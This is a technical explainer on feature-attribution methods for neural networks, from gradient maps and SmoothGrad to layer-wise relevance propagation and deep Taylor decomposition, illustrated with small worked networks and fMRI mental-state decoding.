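# How three families of attribution methods explain a neural network's decision: sensitivity analysis, backward decomposition and reference-based attribution

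## What an attribution method is asked to explain

An attribution method assigns each input feature of a model a number for its contribution to one particular output. In a model that classifies photographs the features are usually pixels, and in a model that processes text they are words or pieces of words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reserve "interpretability" for the extent to which a person can predict or check a model from its structure alone, and use "explanation" broadly to include examples and rules as well. Attribution is the narrower task of dividing a single prediction among the input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which attributes a model's behaviour to its training examples, and from component attribution,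 which attributes it to parts of the model such as single neurons.

### The network as a function

For attribution, a trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the network's decision. The network computes the logits from the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network classifies most of its training examples correctly, after which they stay fixed.

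Two features are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose they are the activity at two points in the brain, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the network has to decide whether the person was looking at faces or at places. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0

The output layer computes a logit of 2h₁ − h₂ = 6 for faces and of h₁ + 3h₂ + 1 = 4 for places. A last function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.88 for faces and 0.12 for places. For problems with several classes, Sarpong and Commey explain the logit of one class. This has a practical advantage over explaining the probability, which depends on all the logits, so "faces" can become more probable only because the evidence for "places" has weakened.

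Many attribution methods start from the gradient, which is the list of the output's partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises h₁ by 0.1 and the faces logit by 0.2, so the partial derivative is 2. For x₂ it is 4. The unit h₂ does not affect either derivative, because its sum is −1 and a small change in either feature leaves that sum below zero.

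Software computes the gradient in a backward pass from the logit to the features. Along each path, it multiplies the weights of the connections and the slopes of the ReLUs (1 where the sum is positive, 0 where it is negative). It then adds the products for all the paths that lead to a feature. A single pass yields the derivatives for every feature, however many there are. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with methods that remove features and rerun the network each time, which can take hours for one image.

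### Decoding a mental state from a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in local blood flow. The scanner records a three-dimensional volume divided into small cells called voxels. A typical volume has several hundred thousand voxels (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2021, *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods*). In mental state decoding, researchers train a model, here a neural network, to tell from such data which mental state a person was in, such as answering questions about a maths problem or about a story. The network's choice is the decoding decision. The network's input can be the scan itself or a map that condenses the scans from one trial of an experiment.

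The researchers usually know the right answer already, because they set the task. They want to know which regions of the brain carry the information, and an accurate network shows only that the information is somewhere in the scan. A simpler statistical model would be easier to interpret. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that predicts the maths grades of students in Portugal from their grades in Portuguese. Its coefficient is 0.77, so it predicts 0.77 points more in maths for each additional point in Portuguese. A neural network given all the recorded facts about the students reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but nobody can interpret any single weight in it the way they can interpret the 0.77.

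An attribution method is meant to explain a single decoding decision. It gives every voxel a relevance score, and mapping these scores onto the brain produces a heatmap. Red commonly marks voxels that raise the output and blue those that lower it, although some methods drop the sign and report only the size of the effect. Each decision has its own heatmap, so a study with a thousand scans produces a thousand heatmaps, which the researchers then have to average or analyse in some other way.

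Explanations also help to catch networks that reach the right answer for a bad reason. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) describes a study of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images from the few hospitals in the training data and noticeably worse on images from new ones. Attribution methods helped to show that the networks had learned to recognise the hospital system and the department where staff took the X-ray, and pneumonia is more common in some departments than in others. A network for diagnosing a disease from brain scans could similarly rely on head movement if patients move more in the scanner than healthy people do.

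### Three families of methods

The 2023 benchmark by Thomas and colleagues groups the prominent attribution methods in brain decoding into three families. Sensitivity analysis scores each voxel by how strongly the output responds to small changes in its value. Backward decomposition splits the output value among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the input, to find how much of the output each voxel contributed. Reference-based attribution identifies which voxels account for the difference between the output for the given input and the output for a reference input chosen to be neutral, such as a map of zeros.

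The boundaries between the families are partly a matter of convention. In 2021 the same three researchers recommended DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which both need a reference input, as backward decomposition methods. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), the preprint of the benchmark, treats reference-based attribution as a separate family. DeepLIFT could reasonably go in either group, since it compares the input with a reference and also passes its scores backward layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues instead separate methods that alter the input from methods that use a backward pass, which puts most members of all three families in the same group. The three-way grouping is more useful for somebody who has to interpret a heatmap, because it sorts methods by what their scores measure rather than by how the software computes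 them.

### Sensitivity and contribution

It is easy to assume that these are competing estimates of one thing, the importance of a feature. Ancona and colleagues have a small example that shows otherwise. A linear model predicts the total capital C that two investments will be worth in ten years:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Somebody puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000. The partial derivatives of C are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks first: one more dollar there adds ten dollars to the final capital, against about one dollar in the other. The contributions have the opposite order, since $105,000 of the capital comes from the first investment and only $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints this last figure as $1,000. That is a misprint, as the total of $115,000 in the same passage requires $10,000.)

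Both rankings are correct. An investor deciding where to put one more dollar needs the derivatives, which in a linear model don't depend on how much money is already in each investment. An accountant explaining where the $115,000 came from needs the contributions. These depend on the amounts invested and on the starting point for the comparison, in this case having invested nothing.

Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution, because they describe how the output responds to infinitesimally small changes around the actual input. They call the contributions a global attribution, because these describe a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline, their word for the reference input. These terms are confusing because most of the literature, including the 2021 article by Thomas and colleagues, calls an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if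 it concerns the model as a whole. In that sense, every method in the three families is local. "Sensitivity" and "contribution" are safer words for the distinction in the investment example.

The paper also remarks that the two tasks converge when the model is linear. In a linear model with a reference of zero, multiplying each derivative by its feature's value gives that feature's exact contribution, which in the example is 1.05 × 100,000 for one feature and 10 × 1,000 for the other. The remark cannot mean that the two tasks rank the features the same way, since the rankings differ in this linear example. The product, called gradient × input, gives the exact contribution because a linear function has the same slope everywhere between zero and the input. In a network with ReLUs, the slope can change between those points, so the derivative at the input may be a poor guide to how the output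 changed along the way.

Plain sensitivity analysis computes only derivatives, whereas backward decomposition and reference-based attribution aim to measure contributions. Gradient × input does not fit this grouping well. The 2023 benchmark introduces it as an extension of gradient analysis, a form of sensitivity analysis, but it measures contribution under the definition of Ancona and colleagues.

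### Completeness and faithfulness

Contributions ought to add up to something. An attribution method has the property of completeness if its relevance scores r₁, …, r_N add up to the output, or to the difference between the output for the actual input x and the output for the reference input x′:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N = f(x) − f(x′)

Other papers call the same property "summation to delta" or, in game theory, "efficiency". In the investment example the sum is $115,000, as the property requires. Gradient × input lacks this property in the small brain network above. The network's faces logit is 0 when both voxels are zero, so complete scores would have to add up to 6. Gradient × input gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first voxel and 4 × 1 = 4 for the second, for a total of 8. The total is too high because gradient × input leaves out the bias of −1 in h₁, which lowers the logit by 2.

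Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the right total, so a method that credited the entire $115,000 to the first investment would satisfy it. The more demanding standard is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies the features that the model used. Researchers often test faithfulness by deleting the features with the highest scores and measuring the model's performance. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should collapse after few deletions. The 2023 benchmark, for example, sets voxels to zero in order of relevance until the network does no better than chance.

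These tests are indirect because nobody has the correct explanation of a real network's decision to compare with. As Ancona and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell an error of the attribution method from an error of the model. If a network identifies the hospital from the corner of an X-ray, a heatmap that highlights that corner is right, even though it looks wrong. Judging by eye therefore favours methods whose results match what people expect. When a test removes parts of an image or scan, the result may resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's reaction may be partly an artefact of the removal. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations and called faithfulness the foundation of evaluation. They take the number of metrics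 as a sign that the field has not agreed on how to measure quality.

### Understanding the model, or the world through the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also distinguish two things that a "correct" explanation could match. One is the process that generated the data, in which certain features are responsible for the label. The other is the model's behaviour, including any reliance on spurious correlations. Faithfulness concerns only the model's behaviour.

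Freiesleben and colleagues make a related distinction between two purposes of explanations. In a model audit, people use explanations to learn about the model, for instance to find faults or check that it meets legal requirements. In scientific inference, they use them to learn about the phenomenon the model was built to predict. An auditor is suspicious of the model and judges it against an outside standard, while a scientist has to trust the model enough to learn from it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that much of the controversy over explanation methods comes from confusing the two purposes.

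The difference matters in brain decoding. Activity in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so a mental state often shows up in a large cluster of them. A network may need only a few voxels from the cluster because the rest add little new information. A perfectly faithful heatmap would then mark only those few. This is the right result for an auditor, but a neuroscientist who took the heatmap for a map of the brain regions involved would miss most of the cluster. Consistent with this, the 2023 benchmark found that the more faithful methods tended to agree less well with other evidence on brain activity.

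Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that scientists check and improve a model over several rounds before drawing conclusions about the world from it. Without further assumptions, those conclusions extend only to associations. A high relevance score may be good evidence that activity in a voxel is associated with seeing faces, but it does not establish that the activity produces the experience, or that the person would stop seeing faces without it.

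## Sensitivity analysis: how the output responds to small changes

Sensitivity analysis takes the partial derivative of the output with respect to a feature as that feature's relevance score. The standard version for deep networks is due to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who tried it on a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They begin with a linear model, whose score for a class is

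S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N·x_N + b

Here the size of a weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters to the score. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives at that image (the first-order Taylor expansion). Laid out as an image, these derivatives form a gradient map, which can be signed or absolute:

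signed: rᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

absolute: rᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute values of the derivatives. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest absolute value. They describe high-scoring pixels as those that need to change least to affect the class score most, and expected these pixels to lie on the object. Thomas and colleagues also use absolute derivatives for the method they call Gradient Analysis in their brain-decoding benchmark.

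### What the absolute value loses

Take again the small network that tells faces from places, with hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and give it a second scan in which x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Now h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 2, so both units are active. The faces logit, 2h₁ − h₂, is 10, and the places logit, h₁ + 3h₂ + 1, is 13. The derivatives of the places logit are

for x₁: 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2

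for x₂: 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5

The signed map shows that more activity at the first point would lower the places logit. The absolute map contains 2 and 5, so it doesn't show that the two points have opposite effects.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a reason for dropping the derivative's sign in photographs. A ball has negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. They recommend keeping the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white. Brain scans are more like the digits, since raised and lowered activity at a point are different findings.

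The sign of the derivative is harder to keep when researchers average the maps of many scans. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, constructed a difficult case from fMRI scans of six people who saw a checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. The classifier had to separate one-sided stimulation from the other two conditions. More activity in the area that responds to the left half should make "one-sided" more probable if the screen was empty, but less probable if the checkerboard was already on the right. The two derivatives have opposite signs and tend to cancel in an average. Squaring them first prevents this but discards the sign, so Rasmussen and colleagues group scans with similar derivatives and make a signed map for each group.

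### Earlier sensitivity maps

The idea is older than deep learning. Rasmussen and colleagues trace it to work on neural networks by Zurada and colleagues in 1994. *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) applied saliency maps to PET scans, a type of brain imaging that uses a radioactive tracer. It focused particularly on data with far more input features than examples, which is usual in brain imaging. *The quantitative evaluation of functional neuroimaging experiments* (Kjems, Hansen and colleagues, 2002) then proposed the sensitivity map as a general way to extract activation maps from statistical models.

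Kjems and colleagues wanted one map for the whole classifier. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used the gradient of the class probability to explain single cases. In one example, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The gradients show that the petals of *Iris setosa* are too small for *versicolor* and those of *Iris virginica* are too large. Averaging the gradients over both species could hide this difference, as could mapping their absolute values.

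Deep networks made such maps more necessary, since nobody can interpret their weights directly. *Deep learning of fMRI big data* (2015) applied a form of sensitivity analysis to a network that decodes seven categories of brain activity.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, with high scores scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with small changes to the input. They gradually altered a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

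Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to every feature, computes the gradient for the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the results:

r = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Here ∇f is the list of partial derivatives, and each εₖ is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues, judging by eye, preferred a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies.

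The signed average estimates the gradient of a smoothed model whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Averaging absolute derivatives does not estimate this gradient. Consider f(x) = |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), at x = 0.1 with σ = 1. About 54 per cent of the noisy copies are positive, where the slope is 1, and 46 per cent are negative, where it is −1. The signed average is about 0.08, which is the slope of the smoothed model, while the absolute average is 1.

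Thomas and colleagues compute SmoothGrad scores by averaging absolute derivatives over 50 noisy copies of a scan, with a noise standard deviation of σ = 1. The scores therefore measure how steeply the model's output changes around the scan, whether it rises or falls. Because σ is fixed, the amount of smoothing depends on the scale of the voxel values.

Adding noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. A white pixel is already at the maximum, so about half of its noisy copies exceed it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range copies and puts their proportion as high as 12.62 per cent.

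### Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that average over noise from methods that change the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass at the ReLUs. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative, and Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative signals arriving from the layer above. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of units that lower the output, and obtained sharper images.

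For the second scan above, the signals that arrive from the faces logit are 2 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. The ordinary gradient is

for x₁: 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3

for x₂: 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3

Guided Backpropagation drops the −1, which leaves 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The two points no longer tie, and neither score is the logit's rate of change. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the faces logit by 0.3, whereas a score of 2 would imply 0.2. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not compute a true gradient and call the result an "imputed version". A stricter variant in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) shows a pixel only if some path from it to the output has only active units and positive derivatives, so many more pixels score zero.

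Guided Backpropagation also has trouble separating classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explained a photograph of a dog and a cat and obtained nearly the same map for either animal. Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In a convolutional layer, each unit computes its value from a small patch of the layer below. Units that apply the same weights at different positions make up a feature map, which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of the class logit over all the positions in feature map Aᵏ to obtain a weight αₖ, and then combines the feature maps:

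L = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Suppose there are two feature maps with two positions each, A¹ = (3, 0) and A² = (1, 4), and the weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The first position gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The second gets −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The Grad-CAM map separates the cat from the dog but is coarse, at 14 × 14 positions in the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to the size of the input and multiplies it, position by position, by the Guided Backpropagation map. The product is detailed and mostly confined to the regions that Grad-CAM selects.

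Thomas and colleagues count Guided Grad-CAM as sensitivity analysis, though the label fits loosely. Grad-CAM multiplies derivatives by activations, so it comes closer to measuring how much a region contributes to the output than how sensitive the output is to that region. Its coarse resolution also limits its use in brain decoding. The networks in the benchmark have three or four convolutional layers, each with a stride of two, so neighbouring positions in the last layer lie 8 or 16 voxels apart.

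### Logit or probability

A gradient map depends on which output the researcher differentiates. Some networks have a single output unit that turns its evidence z into a probability with the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). At z = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.25. At z = 5, the probability is 0.993, but the derivative is only about 0.0066. The gradient of p with respect to the features includes this shrinking factor, but the gradient of z doesn't.

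If there is only one output unit, its slope multiplies every score in a heatmap by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. But when researchers average over scans, the scans about which the model is most certain count least. The poster *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2010) includes the same factor for logistic regression, where it weights each scan's squared derivatives. The fMRI study *Accurately decoding visual information from fMRI data obtained in a realistic virtual environment* also includes the slope of the output unit in its sensitivity scores.

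With several logits, the ranking itself can change. For two classes, the derivative of one class's probability is p(1 − p) times the difference between the derivatives of the two logits. The second scan has a probability of 0.953 for places, so p(1 − p) is 0.045. The scores for places are

from the logit: −2 for x₁ and 5 for x₂

from the probability: 0.045 × (−2 − 3) = −0.23 for x₁ and 0.045 × (5 − 3) = 0.09 for x₂

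The second point ranks first in the logit map because it raises the places logit most. But it also raises the faces logit, so it separates the classes less than the first point does.

Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability, Kjems and colleagues use its logarithm, and Simonyan and colleagues use the logit. For a related technique, Simonyan and colleagues justify using logits by noting that a probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. That is a good reason to use the logit when asking what the network treats as evidence for places. The gradient of the difference between the places and faces logits is better for explaining why the network chose places rather than faces. It compares the classes and, unlike the gradient of the probability, doesn't shrink merely because the network is certain.

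### Does a large gradient mean an important feature?

Researchers often read gradient maps as maps of importance. *Adding the third dimension*, a study of networks that diagnose temporal lobe epilepsy from brain images, presents its gradient maps as showing how strongly each voxel contributed to the classification. The reasoning behind this goes back to the linear model of Simonyan and colleagues:

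1. In a linear model, the size of a weight measures the importance of its feature.
2. Near a given input, a network is approximately linear, with the partial derivatives as weights.
3. The network's behaviour near the input is enough to explain its decision on that input.
4. Therefore the size of a partial derivative measures how important the feature was for the decision.

The claim about linear models is already doubtful, because a weight measures how much the output changes per unit of the feature and so depends on the unit. Recording an investment in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its derivative by a thousand. Pixels avoid this problem because they share a scale, but a weight is still not a contribution, as the example of the two investments showed.

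A network is nearly linear close to its input, and a network made of ReLUs is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input. But if that region is so small that the derivatives change between two images that look identical, the linear approximation describes little beyond the exact image. SmoothGrad gives a steadier answer, but it describes a smoothed version of the network. Smilkov and colleagues also concede that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

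Local sensitivity fails to explain the whole decision when the output is saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to the features that produced it. Baehrens and colleagues note that their explanation is all zeros wherever the class probability is flat. Differentiating the logit instead of the probability removes the flattening caused by softmax, but hidden layers can saturate too.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a different objection. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every gradient map. In the small network, the first scan (x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1) has logits of 6 for faces and 4 for places, and the gradient of the faces logit is 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Adding 10x₁ to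 both logits changes them to 26 and 24 but leaves the probabilities at 0.88 and 0.12. The modified network gives the same probabilities as the original for every scan, but the faces gradient is now 12 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

This is a serious problem for maps of a single logit, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and so does not constrain g. The gradient of the difference between two logits is unaffected, because g cancels, but it can be unreliable for another reason. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients of the training loss can differ greatly between models whose losses are nearly equal. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the output has this effect. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by up to 10.

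Logit gradients often highlight the object in an image, which is puzzling if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a network's logits also contain an implicit model of what inputs from each class look like. The gradient of the faces logit would then show how to make a scan more typical of faces, including in ways that don't help distinguish faces from places. To test this, they trained image classifiers with an additional objective that brought the implicit model closer to the real data. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, though accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. The result supports their hypothesis and shows that a map can improve while the classifier gets worse. In fMRI decoding, McClure and colleagues found that the quality of saliency maps varied widely among models that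 predicted about equally well, and that training with adversarial noise (small changes designed to mislead the model) improved the maps.

A defender of gradients can accept most of this criticism by no longer claiming that they measure importance. A partial derivative correctly shows what to change, which is what the investor wanted to know and what scientists sometimes want to know. Baehrens and colleagues applied their method to drug discovery, where chemists must decide how to modify a compound. On this reading, saturation is not an error, because a score of zero is right if no small change would alter the output. But someone who asks which voxels led a network to decide on faces wants to know what each voxel contributed, and the derivative alone does not show that.

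### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces part of the input and measures how far the output falls. For a single feature, the score is

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of photographs in this way and called the procedure a sensitivity analysis. In a later survey, Sarpong and Commey instead put it among the perturbation methods. Another survey, *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), has a similar category for methods that compare the outputs for an input and a modified copy. The procedure meets the definition of an attribution method under either classification.

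This method differs from a gradient in the size of the change. In the first scan, setting x₁ from 2 to 0 lowers the original faces logit from 6 to 1, for a score of 5. Setting x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers it to 2, for a score of 4. The gradient ranked x₂ first, with a derivative of 4 compared with 2 for x₁. The rankings differ partly because x₁ changes by 2 and x₂ by only 1, and partly because the logit's slope with respect to x₁ changes from 2 to 3 when x₁ falls to 1 and h₂ becomes active. For a tiny change, dividing the drop in the logit by the size of the change would give the derivative.

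Occlusion makes a finite change to the input, so it needs a replacement value, which a gradient does not. If the average scan has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, replacing the points with these averages instead of zeros gives both a score of 2. Occlusion therefore measures a contribution relative to a replacement, which makes it more like reference-based attribution than the gradient map. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection also applies to occlusion. With 10x₁ added to both logits, occluding the first point gives a score of 25 instead of 5. For tests that delete pixels, they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy, and the same advice applies here.

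Occluding one feature at a time also lacks completeness. With zeros as replacements, the two scores add up to 9, although setting both points to zero only lowers the scan's faces logit from 6 to 0. With redundant features, the scores can add up to too little. If either of two voxels is enough to keep the output high, removing just one changes nothing, so both receive a score of zero. Covering larger patches reduces this problem when the redundant voxels are neighbours, but it makes the map coarser.

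## Backward decomposition: splitting the output layer by layer

The best-known form of backward decomposition is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They rejected derivatives as explanations because a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there.

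LRP gives the output unit a relevance equal to the logit of the chosen class. It divides this relevance among the units of the layer below, then divides each of their shares among the units below them, and continues down to the features. A unit that feeds several units above it collects a share from each, and these shares add up to its relevance. Because each step passes on the whole amount, the total is the same at every layer:

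f(x) = sum over the last hidden layer = … = sum over the features

Bach and colleagues interpret this as a conservation law. It is completeness with a comparison output of zero, applied at every layer instead of only at the end.

The simplest way to divide the relevance, now known as LRP-0, follows the forward computation. If unit i has the activation (output value) aᵢ and connects to unit j with the weight wᵢⱼ, it adds aᵢ·wᵢⱼ to the sum in unit j. Its share of unit j's relevance Rⱼ is in proportion to this weighted activation:

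share of i = (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

LRP needs no separate rule for ReLUs, because a ReLU affects how much relevance a unit has but not how LRP divides that relevance among the unit's inputs.

A network without biases shows the arithmetic. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

y = h₁ − h₂ = 2

The weighted activations at the output are 3 and −1, so h₁ has a relevance of 3/2 × 2 = 3 and h₂ has −1/2 × 2 = −1. Within h₁, the features supplied 1 and 2, and their shares are also 1 and 2. Within h₂ they supplied 2 and −1. Dividing the relevance of −1 in that proportion gives −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The scores are therefore

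x₁: 1 − 2 = −1

x₂: 2 + 1 = 3

They add up to 2, as they should. Part of the credit for x₂ comes from h₂, a unit that lowers the output. By reducing the activation of h₂, x₂ indirectly raised the output.

### Conservation leaves the rule open

Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and stress that many procedures satisfy them. In their counterexample, LRP divides a linear classifier's output among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The shares add up to the output, but every feature gets a share with the same sign as the output, even a feature whose term has the opposite sign. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) observe in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that one number can be split among several features in infinitely many ways.

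Researchers have proposed several rules, each meant to correct a weakness of LRP-0. The table shows what four of them do in the first layer of the worked network, with LRP-0 at the output in every case.

| Rule in the first layer | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −0.67 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Positive weights only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

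The epsilon rule handles sums whose terms nearly cancel. If x₂ were 3.9 instead of 2, h₂ would be only 0.05 and would hardly affect the output, but LRP-0 would still derive scores of −2 for x₁ and 1.95 for x₂ from it. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator (or subtracts it, if the sum is negative). With ε = 1, the two scores from h₂ shrink to about −0.10 and 0.09. However, ε absorbs some relevance, which is why the total in the table is 1.75. As ε grows, it eventually absorbs all the relevance.

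In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues proposed the gamma rule, which reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γ·w⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.25, positive weights grow by a quarter. The contributions to h₂ become 2.5 and −1, for a total of 1.5, so its relevance of −1 splits into −1.67 and 0.67. The contributions to h₁ grow in equal proportion, so its split does not change.

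As γ increases, the gamma rule approaches the positive-weights rule, which ignores negative weights. All of the relevance of h₂ then goes to x₁, and x₂ gets none of it, even though x₂ lowered the unit's activation. If the positive-weights rule is applied at the output as well, it drops h₂ and gives 0.67 and 1.33. Many papers call the positive-weights rule the z⁺ rule or LRP-α₁β₀. The second name refers to a more general rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately, by α and β, which users set. For units with non-negative inputs, setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves only the positive weights.

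### Why practitioners mix rules

No single rule works equally well for all models and data, according to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016). For example, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for the image classifier CaffeNet, while the positive-weights rule was more stable for GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier.

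Different rules also suit different parts of a network. Near the output, negative evidence helps distinguish one class from another, so a rule that discards it loses information relevant to the decision. Closer to the pixels, LRP-0 combines many positive and negative contributions, and its maps tend to be noisy. A common compromise therefore uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, where each unit receives input from the whole layer below, and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison for the geosciences, notes that other researchers had suggested this mixture as best practice. It also describes a variant that spreads relevance evenly over the inputs of the lowest layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the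 middle layers and, near the pixels, a rule for inputs with a limited range.

Mixing rules across layers gives the user more settings to choose. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions using the positive-weights rule in every hidden layer as an alternative with no free parameter. The paper that introduced the gamma rule advises users to inspect their network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) criticise this advice because it leaves the choice of rule to the user.

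### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a principle behind the rules. They begin with a root point x̃, an input at which the output is zero, and approximate the function by its slope there. Each feature then scores

rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

For a photograph that a network classifies as a building, they suggest that a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. They call this a neutral data point, and it serves the same purpose as a reference input.

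Finding such a point for a whole network is slow, and the nearest one may look identical to the original image. Montavon and colleagues therefore split the problem into many small ones, with a separate root point for each unit. The unit h₂ in the worked network is an example. Its activation is 1, and it falls to zero at any point where 2x₁ = 0.5x₂. Different choices among these points produce different rules:

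| Rule | Root point for h₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (0.17, 0.67) | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Positive weights only | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest root point | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Inputs limited to 0–4 | (0.67, 2.67) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

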